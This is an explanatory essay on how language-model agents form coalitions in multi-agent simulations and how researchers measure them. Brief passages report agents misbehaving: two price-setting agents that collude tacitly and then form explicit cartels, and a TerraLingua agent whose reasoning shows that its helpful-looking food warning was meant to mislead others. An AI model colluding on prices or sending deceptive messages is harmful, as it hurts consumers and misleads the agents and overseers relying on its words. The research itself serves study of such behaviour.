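# How language-model agents with assigned roles form coalitions in simulations, and what this shows about group behaviour

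## What these simulations are and what counts as a coalition

In a language-model simulation of group behaviour, researchers put several AI agents into a shared situation and record how they treat each other. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, produces text in reply to text. Researchers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop that supplies a role, a record of past events and a set of possible actions. One agent may play a country's delegate, another a shopkeeper or a member of a team called Blue. The scenario is the situation they share, including its rules, resources, communication channels and payoffs. A run is one complete simulation.

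In many runs, some of the agents form a coalition. Here that means two or more agents, but not all of them, that treat each other better than they treat outsiders, or act together against outsiders or without them. Some researchers hope these coalitions can teach them about parties, cartels and alliances among people. Others expect companies to run large numbers of agents side by side and want to know which will team up. Both groups have to ask where a coalition came from. If an agent's instructions call it a loyal member of Blue and it then favours Blue, the run shows little more than that the model follows instructions.

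### From rule-based agents to Smallville

Simulated societies are older than language models. In classical models, such as Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996, a programmer writes each agent's behaviour as a set of rules. Game designers built the characters of The Sims in much the same way. The agents could together produce patterns that no rule described, but each agent could do only what the programmer had thought of.

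Language models loosened that limit, because they can produce a plausible reply to a situation nobody scripted. In 2022, Meta's Cicero negotiated with human players in the board game Diplomacy. The present wave of simulated societies began a year later with *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which put 25 agents into a small simulated town called Smallville. All of them ran on a version of ChatGPT, and each started from a one-paragraph description. The paragraph for John Lin covers his job as a pharmacist, his wife and son, and his opinion of the neighbours. It also says that he and his colleague Tom Moreno are friends who like to discuss local politics.

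Much of the work went into memory. The program stored every event an agent observed as a dated sentence. Before each decision, it scored the stored sentences for how recently the agent had used them, how important they were (the model rated this from 1 to 10) and how closely they matched the present situation. It weighted the three scores equally and put the sentences with the highest totals into the prompt. Two or three times a day, the model also drew general conclusions from recent memories, a step Park and colleagues call reflection. It also drafted plans for the day. The program stored these conclusions and plans alongside the observed events.

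In the best-known result, the researchers gave one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at her café. Two simulated days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and five of the twelve she had reached came. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments and four had expressed interest but never planned to go. The spread of the news was emergent, meaning that it arose from the agents' interactions and was not in anyone's instructions. The idea of the party and one guest's crush on another were not emergent. The party was not a coalition, since the guests did not turn against anyone or shut anyone out.

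In Smallville, Isabella rarely refused suggestions, even those that had little to do with her character, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. Park and colleagues suspect the cause is instruction tuning, the training that makes a model polite and helpful to users. This weakness bears directly on later work because a model that agrees to nearly everything will also agree to an alliance.

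### One turn of an agent

Suppose that four towns, Harrow, Calder, Moss and Weir, share a reservoir that yields 90 units of water a month. Each month every delegate requests an amount. If the requests add up to more than 90, the program cuts them all in proportion. Any three delegates can vote to cap the fourth at 20 units. An invented role description for one of them might read:

> You are the delegate of Harrow, a farming town of 4,000 people. Your council needs water for the July planting. You speak plainly and dislike owing favours.

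At the start of the third month, the program assembles a prompt for Harrow containing the role description, the rules, what Harrow can see of the scenario, and the record of past events. The record includes the second month's requests, which were 60 units for Weir and 20 for each of the other three towns. These came to 120 in all, so Weir received 45 and the others 15 each. The prompt ends with the actions Harrow can take. The model returns a request for 20 units and a private message to Calder proposing that Harrow, Calder and Moss vote to cap Weir. Once all four agents have replied, the program calculates the new shares, delivers the messages, and adds each event to the records of the agents who witnessed it. Then the fourth month begins.

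The model does not change between months. Everything Harrow "remembers" about Weir is text that the program has put back into the prompt, so Harrow cannot "remember" an event that is no longer in the record.

Published set-ups vary this cycle. *Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) splits each round into communication, planning, action and update. Agents speak one after another, so later speakers can react to earlier ones, and the program shuffles the order every round. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a grid world from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, agents must find food to survive and see only the cells around them. At each step, an agent picks one action, may broadcast a message to its neighbours, and writes a short note that it receives at the next step. The program collects all the actions, then carries them out in random order. *Emergence World* (Akkil,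 Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives every agent three separate memories, one of which stores a label for each acquaintance. The available labels include "alliance".

### Three strengths of coalition

The weakest form of coalition that researchers report is unequal treatment, as when Harrow gives its spare water to Calder and none to Weir. Researchers usually measure this as favouritism, which is what an agent gives to a member of its own group minus what it gives to an outsider. A stronger form is open agreement, where Harrow proposes a pact and Calder explicitly accepts it. This kind of coalition is an alliance. The strongest form is joint action that the members keep up even when they give something up to do so, as when Weir offers Harrow ten extra units to abstain and Harrow still votes for the cap.

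Measured favouritism depends heavily on whether an agent has to give something up to help its group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, sorted agents into groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold and had them divide ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. For gpt-4.1-mini, the group label alone raised favouritism by 6.23 points when the deciding agent could keep nothing, but by only 1.84 when it could keep points for itself. The effect shrank in all twelve models where it had been large. Chen concludes that models are encouraged to act out their group membership when they have nothing to lose. A six-point gap under those conditions is therefore poor evidence that two agents would support each other when doing so meant giving something up.

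Agents in *TerraLingua* can send messages, including declarations of alliance, without using energy. A second language model, the judge, reads the logs and applies the tag "Coalition Formed" when two or more agents declare an alliance or agreement. One of the paper's examples of explicit coalition formation is a greeting in which an agent tells two others that it is ready "to collaborate and explore". The agent names no outsider, and nobody commits to giving anything up. A separate tag covers coalitions that agents maintain through repeated support or defence, which is much closer to the strong sense of "coalition".

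In a similar case from Smallville, John Lin was asked about the coming election and replied that he, his neighbour Yuriko and Tom had all agreed to vote for Sam Moore. In another conversation that Park and colleagues print, Tom tells Isabella that he dislikes Moore. The two excerpts may come from different runs, but either way, one agent's report of an agreement does not establish that the others agreed to it.

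Agents can also take costly joint action without any agreement. Wu and colleagues had two agents play competing firms that set prices for the same product. When the firms could not exchange messages, they settled at a price of about 7. The competitive equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, was 6, and a full cartel would have charged 8. Above the equilibrium, a firm can gain by undercutting its rival, at least for a while, so each was giving up profit. Economists call this tacit collusion. When the firms could exchange messages, they made explicit price agreements and ended near 8.

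Researchers have practical reasons to stop at the weak end. Having an agent allocate ten points yields a number from a single call to the model, and thousands of calls are affordable. Showing that agents stay loyal against their own interest takes longer runs, a real incentive to defect and a record of which agents resisted it. The words "coalition" and "alliance" then hide the difference, because in human politics they imply commitments.

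### How far the set-up asks for a coalition

Set-ups differ in how strongly they push agents together, and the stronger the push, the less surprising a coalition is. They fall into four degrees of prompting, judged by what the agents can read. The differences matter in practice because *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, found steering in about half of the instructions it examined.

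In simulations at the top of the scale, agents are told to form a coalition. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) has agents for the Flemish political parties negotiate a government after the 2019 election and compares the result with the coalition that three of those parties actually formed. Because the agents are told to form a coalition, the fact that they do so is not a finding, although the coalition's terms may be. An experiment by Wu and colleagues indicates how strongly an instruction can affect agents' behaviour. They had 24 agents each choose a number, and added the sentence "You must cooperate with other players" to some prompts. With that sentence, all 24 agents chose the same number after one round of discussion in all 15 runs, whereas without it their choices converged more gradually.

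At the next level down, the rules reward agents for acting together. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) treats the agents as players in a hedonic game, where each player cares only about who is in its own coalition. It assigns every possible coalition a value based on how well its members would perform a task together. The reservoir scenario also belongs at this level, because three towns can vote together to cap the fourth town's water use.

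In the number game, the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins 100 credits, and players who tie each receive the full 100. If all 24 players choose the same number, they all win, for a total of 2,400 credits instead of the 100 that a single winner would receive. Wu and colleagues call this convergence spontaneous cooperation, which they define as cooperation without instructions to cooperate. The players were given no such instructions, but the prize rule rewards them for converging. A pact among all 24 players also leaves no outsiders, so it does not meet the definition of a coalition.

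Other set-ups merely permit coalitions. The default prompt in *TerraLingua* tells agents they have no set goal and lists things they are free to do, including "cooperate, compete, fight". It recommends none of these, but it reminds the model at every step that it can cooperate.

At the bottom of the scale, the text does not mention coalitions. A variant of the same grid world deletes those closing remarks and leaves only the physical rules, which still let an agent give energy to a neighbour or take it away. The two price-setting firms also belong here. Their prompts told each firm to maximise its own profit and to talk about whatever might help. Matching high prices raised profits, but the demand formula was hidden, so the firms could learn this only from their results.

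### Four possible sources

Knowing how much agents were prompted to form a coalition is not enough to tell what produced it. The cause may be the role description, the rules, the interaction itself or the underlying model (the language model that runs the agent).

John Lin's and Tom Moreno's role descriptions made them friends with a shared interest in politics before the first turn, so a joint campaign between them would owe much to those descriptions. Roles in *Emergence World* are looser. Each is a title, such as conflict mediator or resource strategist, that biases an agent's conduct but rules out no action. The rules of that world encourage alliances more than the roles do. A proposal needs 70 per cent approval to pass, so an agent that wants a new law has to find supporters.

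Akkil and colleagues also varied the underlying model. They ran five worlds for 15 days with identical roles and starting conditions. Four worlds each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. The outcomes ranged from stable government by deliberation to the death of the whole population. Agents in the mixed world behaved differently from agents running on the same model in a single-model world, which suggests that interaction with other agents also affects behaviour. However, each condition had only one world, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

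An effect of the prompt's text can be mistaken for a property of the model. For example, agents might cooperate less with teammates from another model family because the writing style is unfamiliar, or only because a label names the family. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a test with false labels, which traced the effect to the label visible in the prompt.

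The general remedy is to change one source and hold the others fixed, as Chen did for labels, shared history and models. On gpt-4.1-mini, with points at stake, ten rounds of shared history added 3.77 points of favouritism to the 1.84 that came from the label. GPT-6 Astra, in the same game with the same labels, split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Shared history therefore added a good deal of favouritism on one model and almost none on the other, so neither result can be generalised to all language models.

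### Claims about AI systems and claims about people

A simulation can support a claim about the agents themselves, for instance that two pricing programs will collude if a company deploys them. It can also stand in for human society, with agents representing voters or firms. *The PIMMUR Principles* separates these aims, which call for different evidence. Claims about agents need repeated runs, several wordings of the prompt and conditions that resemble real use. Claims about human society also need data from people and some assurance that the model has not recognised a famous experiment and repeated its known result.

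Wu and colleagues compared the agents' choices in their number game with those of 61,140 people who had played a version run by The New York Times, and found the same peak at 33 in both. The agents in this comparison chose without any discussion. The match therefore suggests that the model reproduces a common human guess, but does not show whether people would have converged after talking, as the agents did. The comparison in *Digital Pantheon* with the real Flemish government is more relevant because it concerns an actual coalition. But the 2019 agreement has been public for years, and a recent model's training data may well contain it.

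## How researchers detect and measure coalitions

Some experiments have a built-in measure, such as how an agent divides points between a member of its own group and an outsider, whether any agent would rather switch groups (Nash stability), or the Coalition Influence Score for simulated parties. Less structured simulations produce thousands of logged messages and actions, and it isn't obvious where to look in them for a coalition. Researchers can turn the log into a network of who dealt with whom, have a judge model label what happened, or test statistically whether the group is more than a set of separate agents. These methods can give different results for the same run because each measures something different.

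### Networks of who helps whom

Suppose two more towns, Fenby and Oster, join the reservoir, and the program records which towns give spare water to which others. In the table, a 1 means the town on the left gave water to the town at the top at least once during the year.

| Helper | Harrow | Calder | Moss | Weir | Fenby | Oster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calder | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
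| Moss | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weir | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Fenby | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Oster | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

Reciprocity is the share of these entries that have a matching entry in the other direction, which here is eight out of eleven, or 0.73. If the eleven entries had been placed at random, about a third would have had a match.

Suppose a researcher suspects that Harrow, Calder and Moss form a northern bloc and that Weir, Fenby and Oster form a southern one. The same-group edge ratio is the share of links (edges, in network terms) that stay inside a bloc. Here ten of the eleven links do, so the ratio is 0.91. If towns helped each other without regard to bloc, the ratio would be 0.40, because each town shares a bloc with two of the five other towns.

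Modularity also allows for the fact that some agents have more links than others. It is the share of links inside the blocs minus the share to expect if every agent kept its number of links but the links joined agents at random. Count two towns as linked if either helped the other. That makes seven links, six of them inside a bloc. Seven links have fourteen ends, and each bloc holds seven of them. A random link would therefore have both ends in the north with probability 1/4, and both in the south with probability 1/4:

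Q = 6/7 − (1/4 + 1/4) = 0.36

A modularity of zero means that the blocs contain no more links than expected by chance. Assortativity by group rescales modularity so that 1 means no links cross between groups. In this case it is 0.36 divided by 0.50, or 0.71. Researchers also calculate assortativity for other attributes, such as age or region.

Researchers test whether a score of 0.36 could arise by chance by comparing the network with shuffled versions of itself. The usual shuffle swaps the ends of links but keeps each agent's number of partners the same. With six towns, researchers can list every possible outcome. There are 54 networks that give each town its actual number of partners, and the north-south split reaches 0.36 in only one of them, so a score that high would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

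That holds only if the researcher named the blocs before looking at the data. An algorithm that searches for the best split has more chances to find a high-scoring one. Six of the 54 networks can be split into two three-town blocs with a modularity of 0.36, which raises the figure to 11 per cent. Shuffling the bloc labels instead of the links would not help much here. There are only ten ways to divide six towns into two groups of three, so even a perfect split would have at least a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance.

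### What a link stands for

All these numbers would stay the same if the five entries among Weir, Fenby and Oster recorded thefts instead of gifts. *TerraLingua* has this problem. Its program builds a network by adding up weighted events. A sighting counts 0.1, a message 0.5, a gift of energy 1, a theft −1, an exchange of written objects 5 and a parental tie 10. Before it searches for communities, the program drops the minus signs, so conflict ties two agents together just as cooperation does, and a community may be a feud. The judge's instructions include a warning that members of a group need not be friendly. The program also sums over the whole run, so a community can include agents who were never alive at the same time.

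A similar problem affects the reciprocity measure in *Experimental evidence on the emergent social network patterns of LLM-driven multi-agent system* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study ran nine simulations of 64 agents for 150 rounds each and found more reciprocity than in shuffled networks. The weighted version of the measure ignores signs, so two agents who dislike each other equally count as reciprocating. The model also estimates the strength of each tie. After an interaction, it reads the agents' existing relationship and raises or lowers the score by up to three points, so some of the reciprocity may come from how the model scores a pleasant exchange. Agents from the same community were also more likely to form new ties with each other, but each agent's profile named its team, and this measure cannot separate a preference that grew out of interaction from one that the role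 description suggested.

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), Alisch, Murthy and colleagues let fifty agents with no assigned goals post publicly, send private messages or join group workspaces. The agents formed clearly clustered networks. Across ten runs from the same starting point, modularity averaged 0.43, a level typical of human social networks, and reciprocity in private messages averaged 0.82. Both figures measure contact, and high reciprocity is weak evidence of loyalty because a model trained to be helpful will usually answer a message. High modularity is not distinctive either, since networks generated by GPT-4.1-mini in *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026) had a modularity of 0.50, against 0.38 for real ones.

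Assortativity depends heavily on how agents meet. *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) reports values close to 1 for one model across many attributes. In experiments of this type, agents pick partners from a list that states each candidate's attributes, so they have little other information to base their choice on. When Alisch and colleagues let agents discover each other through conversation, they found no preference for partners from the same region and only a weak one for partners with similar personalities.

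Even real similarity between partners does not show that they chose each other because of it. On Chirper, a social network of language-model agents, members of the same community post similar content. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) raises the possibility that they became similar only after they began following each other.

### Transcripts coded by a judge model

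A judge model can pick up what a network leaves out, such as whether two agents made a pact or broke one. In *TerraLingua*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the combined logs of each community that the network analysis has found. At every step, the log gives each member's action, message, private memory and observations. The judge assigns tags from a fixed list, four of which concern coalitions directly:

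| Tag | What the judge looks for | What it can miss or mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition Formed | Two or more agents explicitly declare an alliance or agreement | A friendly greeting can qualify, a silent pact cannot |
| Coalition Broken | An explicit dissolution or betrayal | Partners who quietly stop helping |
| Coordinated Attack | Several agents target the same victim at nearly the same time | Separate agents may happen to want the same food |
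| Coalition Maintenance | Repeated support or defence among allies | Habitual generosity can look like loyalty |

The first three tags mark events, and the last marks a pattern over time. For each tag, the judge must quote the log word for word and give a confidence score from 0 to 10. It must leave out any tag that scores below 3. A pattern needs quotations from at least two steps. The model then checks the tags against the log and can pass, revise or delete them. The instructions don't allow it to redo the annotation from scratch, so this audit is better at removing false alarms than at finding coalitions the first reading missed.

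The published figure for each tag is the number of annotations in a community divided by the number of agents in it, averaged over runs. This figure doesn't measure how often agents form coalitions, although it is easy to misread that way. The judge merges similar events into one entry, so ten pacts may count as one. It also reads one community at a time, so it can miss an alliance between agents whom the network analysis put in different communities.

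The *TerraLingua* team compared the judge's analyses with human assessments, the usual check on this kind of coding. The standard statistic for agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The correction matters for coalitions because they are rare in most logs. Suppose a person and a judge model read the same 100 stretches of log and each mark five as "Coalition Formed", with only one in common. They agree on 92 stretches, 91 of which neither marked. Two coders who each marked five at random would agree on 90.5 on average, so kappa is only 0.16. On the usual scale, which *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) applies to language models, a kappa of up to 0.2 is slight agreement and one above 0.8 is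 almost perfect. One condition in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) had a similar gap, with a raw agreement of 0.93 and a kappa of 0.20.

Good models now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, at least on some tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original annotators of a set of texts at about 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, compared with 0.45 among the annotators themselves. Precise definitions improve agreement. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), six models coded the same transcripts under two sets of instructions. Their kappa with a human coder was 0.68 to 0.81 with simple marker rules and 0.84 to 0.91 with a full codebook.

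A model can disagree with human coders without being wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu and Tian (2026) had an expert compare pairs of codings of teachers' messages without knowing who had produced them. The models agreed with the human coders much less than the humans agreed with each other, yet the expert preferred human and model coding about equally often. High agreement also doesn't make a tag valid. Two coders can agree perfectly on which messages declare an alliance, but this doesn't show whether the agents kept to it.

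### Is the group more than its members?

Another approach tests whether the group's behaviour contains information that no single member's behaviour does, instead of looking for particular ties. It is based on mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Time-delayed mutual information compares things at different times, such as this month's requests and next month's water level.

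Partial information decomposition splits that information by where it comes from. Imagine that Harrow and Calder each vote yes or no at random, and that their votes affect whether a sluice opens next month. If the sluice follows Harrow's vote alone, the information is unique to Harrow. If the two always vote alike and the sluice follows them, either vote is enough to predict it, and the information is redundant. If the sluice opens only when the votes differ, neither vote alone gives any clue, but the two together settle the matter. Information of this last kind is synergistic. For two sources, the total is a sum:

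total information = redundant + unique to Harrow + unique to Calder + synergistic

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that researchers call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters. They acknowledge that the data give only three equations for the four unknowns above, so researchers must also choose a definition of redundancy, and no definition suits every case. They also acknowledge that the full decomposition becomes unmanageable with six or more sources, so researchers analyse pairs or triplets of sources or use summary scores instead.

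A test for synergy is also an unreliable way to detect coalitions. It can miss a perfectly united one, such as three towns that always vote together, because each town's vote repeats the others' and the information is redundant. It can also come out positive for a group that has no outsiders and so isn't a coalition.

The main application to language-model agents is a guessing game in Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Ten agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate or see each other's guesses, and they do not know how many agents are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 55, ten guesses of 5 give 50 and ten guesses of 6 give 60, so agents who all reason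 alike keep alternating between too low and too high. They would reach the target if five guessed 5 and five guessed 6.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. In the second, each agent also had a role description with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added what Riedl calls a theory-of-mind prompt, an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

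Riedl converted each guess into its distance from an equal share of the target and sorted it as high or low. One test measured synergy, the information about two agents' next guesses that is available only from their current guesses taken together. Another compared how well the group's total error predicted its own next value with the sum of how well each agent's guess predicted that value. Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled data. Some shuffles mixed guesses between agents, which destroys stable roles, and others moved blocks of rounds, which disrupts coordination over time.

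Both tests found synergy when results were pooled over many groups, but the evidence from single groups was much weaker. On the group-error test, only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed the 5 per cent significance threshold, fewer than expected by chance. On the pair test, 37 per cent of the plain groups passed, as did 44 per cent of those with role descriptions and 18 per cent of those with the theory-of-mind prompt.

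The instruction to think about others had its clearest effect on stability. In groups given this instruction, the combined guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error, while in the other two conditions they had almost no predictive value. Agents also differed more consistently, with some tending to guess high and others low. But adding a third agent did not improve on the prediction from the best pair. Riedl concludes that each agent was adjusting to the shared feedback and not forming bonds with particular partners, whom it could not observe. Riedl calls this analysis a "coalition test", but "coalition" here means any three agents, whether or not they are allied.

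The choice of comparison data also changed which groups showed synergy on the pair test. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels and subtracted what agents would do if each halved the range on its own, only the theory-of-mind groups showed it. When he removed a straight-line time trend instead, only the other two conditions did.

The theory-of-mind prompt told agents to consider whether others were guessing higher or lower and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", so complementary roles in that condition were partly instructed. Groups with this prompt did not succeed significantly more often than the rest. Across conditions, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups high in both did better, which fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different contributions. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while the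 small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

### One run is one observation

Agents in the same run read each other's messages and react to the same events. If Weir takes too much water in the first month, five towns may turn against it for that one reason. Counting their reactions as five independent pieces of evidence makes a result look far more certain than it is. Under a standard correction, if the behaviour of any two agents in a run has a correlation of 0.1, then 50 agents provide as much information as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.1), or about eight, independent ones.

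Ties in the same run, like agents, are not independent of one another. Chen and colleagues merged the networks from their nine runs and analysed 2,726 ties in one regression, which found that lopsided ties were much less likely to be mutual. Because the ties came from only nine separate runs, the sample has far fewer than 2,726 independent observations. An unreturned tie is also lopsided almost by definition. In Riedl's game, by contrast, each group is a separate run with its own target, and he computes a result for each group before combining them.

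Alisch and colleagues ran the same simulation of 50 agents ten times. The agents began each run with the same role descriptions and empty histories, so the runs differed only through randomness in the model's replies and the timing of turns. Of 37 measures, 32 were stable from run to run, including modularity. Assortativity was not stable, so a single run could easily have given a misleading picture of who prefers whom.

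Some pairs also formed lasting ties in several worlds. The number that did so in at least four of the ten was 1.9 times what would be expected from shuffled networks. The effect was undetectable with only five worlds, which is the number of runs per condition in *TerraLingua*. Repeating a set-up also supports claims only about that set-up. When Alisch and colleagues ran ten worlds with the same role descriptions on another model, Llama 4 Scout, pairs recurred no more often than expected by chance.

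### Measuring words and actions apart

Language models readily produce friendly messages, and in most simulations sending them uses no resources. Suppose each of the six towns also sends every other town a greeting. The greetings link all fifteen pairs of towns, and six of these links lie inside a bloc, so the modularity of the north-south split in the greetings is 6/15 − 1/2, or −0.10. Adding the greetings to the seven links of help gives 22 links, twelve of them inside a bloc, and a modularity of 0.05. The combined network hardly shows the two blocs, even though the water transfers still divide the towns that way.

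The opposite mistake is to look only for declarations. The two firms in Wu and colleagues' pricing experiment kept prices high without exchanging a message, so a judge searching for explicit agreements would have found none. Researchers can avoid both errors by recording separately what agents promised and what they gave, took or voted for. They can then calculate how many declared allies later supported each other even when it left them worse off, and how much support came without any declaration.

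Researchers should keep agents' private reasoning in a third record. In *TerraLingua*, one agent left a note warning others that food was scarce in the south, but wrote in its reasoning that the note was meant to keep them away. A coder who saw only the note would have classified it as helping.

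## What game theory predicts, and a test of it

A record of who helped whom can show that a group formed, but researchers need to know the payoffs to tell whether its members were better off in it. Once they know what each agent would get in every possible group, they can use game theory to work out which ways of dividing the agents into groups give no one a reason to leave. The rules alone should produce those coalitions. If the agents form different ones, the cause is something other than the rules, such as the role descriptions, the wording of the prompt or the underlying model.

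### Hedonic games

Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, started from the fact that people care which groups they belong to. They made each player's utility depend on the goods the player consumes and the coalition the player is in. Later work mostly dropped the goods. In what economists now call a hedonic game, each player ranks the groups it could belong to and cares only about which one it is in. Households and sports clubs fit this description fairly well.

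The reservoir towns do not fit a hedonic game, in which each player cares only about who is in its own coalition. If Weir stands alone, its water supply still depends on whether Harrow, Calder and Moss have joined forces to cap it. A hedonic game can therefore show whether a coalition's members want to stay together, but not how the coalition affects outsiders. Other theories predict coalitions from voting power (how often a member's votes decide the result) or from structural balance (the idea that friends tend to share enemies).

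### Three tests of stability

Suppose Harrow, Calder and Moss can each run a pumping station alone or share one, and care only about whom they share with. The table gives two sets of preferences, best first, with each group written as its members' initials.

| Town | Unwanted guest | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow | HC, H, HCM, HM | HC, HM, H, HCM |
| Calder | HC, C, HCM, CM | CM, HC, C, HCM |
| Moss | HCM, HM, CM, M | HM, CM, M, HCM |

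A division is Nash-stable if no single player would rather move to another group or be alone. A player can join a group without its consent. With the "unwanted guest" preferences, if Harrow and Calder share a station and Moss is alone, the division is not Nash-stable, because Moss would rather join them.

A division is individually stable if no player can gain by joining another group without making someone in that group worse off. Harrow and Calder would both be worse off if Moss joined them, so the division is individually stable. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) is the usual source for these tests of one player's move.

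A division is core-stable if no set of players could form a new group that all of them prefer to their present ones. Any new group here would have to include Harrow or Calder, and both are already in their favourite group, so this division is core-stable.

No division is Nash-stable with these preferences, because Moss always wants company and anyone grouped with Moss wants to leave. If Moss preferred to be alone, the same division would pass all three tests.

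With the "cycle" preferences, every division fails all three. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012) uses this example, with letters for towns, to show that a core-stable division need not exist. Each town would rather have one partner than none, but Harrow prefers Calder to Moss, Calder prefers Moss to Harrow, and Moss prefers Harrow to Calder. If Harrow and Calder pair up, Calder leaves for Moss, which accepts because it would otherwise be alone. Moss then leaves for Harrow, and Harrow leaves for Calder, which restores the first pair. Agents that keep changing partners in a simulation may therefore be following their preferences correctly.

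Suksompong (2018) points out in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* that neither Nash stability nor core stability implies the other. Suppose three towns each prefer a group of all three to being alone, and being alone to being in a pair. If all three are alone, the division is Nash-stable because no town gains by joining one other. It is not core-stable, because all three would gain by joining together. A Nash test covers only moves by one agent at a time, so it cannot detect a group that would do better by leaving together.

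Nash stability is also hard to achieve with many players. Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024), in *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*, studied games in which each player assigns random values to the others and judges a group by the sum of its members' values. As the number of players grows, the chance that any Nash-stable division exists tends to zero, although individually stable ones usually exist. If many agents often reach Nash stability, we should therefore look to the structure of the payoffs for an explanation.

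Equal sharing helps by guaranteeing that some division is both core-stable and individually stable, though it doesn't guarantee that any is Nash-stable. If the members of a group split its earnings equally, they all give the group the same score. Woeginger presents a short proof, due to Farrell and Scotchmer, that a core-stable division then always exists. The group with the highest score forms first. Its members can do no better, so none of them will join a breakaway group. The remaining players then form groups in the same way.

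### A payoff formula for teams of language models

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) apply this theory to language models in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*. Their agents sort themselves into teams to answer questions that call for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each subject a team is as good as its best member, but larger teams have higher coordination costs. A team of k members has the value

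value = skill − 0.15 × k^1.3

and each member gets an equal share of it. The cost is 0.15 for an agent on its own, 0.37 for a pair, 0.63 for a team of three and 0.91 for a team of four.

This formula does not guarantee a Nash-stable division, as the authors show with a strong agent of skill 1 and a weak one of skill 0.4. Alone, they get 0.85 and 0.25. Together they produce 1 − 0.37 = 0.63, or about 0.32 each. As in the unwanted guest example, the weak agent gains by joining and the strong one gains by leaving, so neither working alone nor working together is Nash-stable.

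Guo, Wu and Yiu exclude such cases by assuming that any move that benefits the agent making it also raises the combined value of all the teams. Six agents can be divided into teams in only a finite number of ways, so the combined value cannot keep rising, and the moves must eventually stop at a Nash-stable division.

That argument only works if agents can tell which team pays more, and language models often can't. The authors call an agent's preferences ε-rational if it reliably picks the better team only when the payoffs differ by more than ε. To estimate ε, they asked models to choose between pairs of teams with known payoffs and looked for the gap at which wrong choices fell below half. That is a lenient standard, since random choices would be wrong half the time. The estimates were 0.15 for GPT-4, 0.14 for Claude 3 and 0.22 for Llama 3. The theorem requires ε to be less than half the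 smallest payoff difference. The authors put that difference at 0.082, so ε must be below 0.041, and all three estimates are more than three times that limit.

Guo, Wu and Yiu therefore derive a weaker bound, based on how consistently agents answer when asked the same question again. They count about fifteen decisions in a typical run, five of them close calls. Agents are consistent 86 per cent of the time on close calls and 98 per cent of the time on the rest. If all the answers are consistent, the run reaches a stable division with an estimated probability of 0.90. Multiplying these figures gives

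0.86^5 × 0.98^10 × 0.90 ≈ 0.35

so at least 35 per cent of runs should end in a stable division. The multiplication treats the decisions as independent, which the authors acknowledge is a simplification. The 0.90 comes from the experiment itself, as the share of consistent runs that ended stable, so the bound is not a prediction made in advance. The theory alone guarantees only 0.38 for that factor, which lowers the bound to just under 0.15.

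### The experiment

The six agents were two copies each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Guo, Wu and Yiu scored each agent's skills on samples of existing tests, and the scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.81. In each round, the agents saw the current teams and the question, and each chose to stay or move, but only one agent moved. The run ended when every agent chose to stay. If that had not happened after 30 rounds, the authors counted the run as unstable. The agents could not exchange messages, so they could not form an alliance.

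The authors did 400 runs in each of six conditions, 2,400 in all. Each team answered by majority vote, and accuracy in the table is the share of questions that teams got right.

| Method of choosing teams | Runs counted as stable | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28.3% | – | 0.58 |
| Highest immediate payoff | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Plain question to the agent | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
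| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Majority of several reasoned answers | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Structured protocol | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

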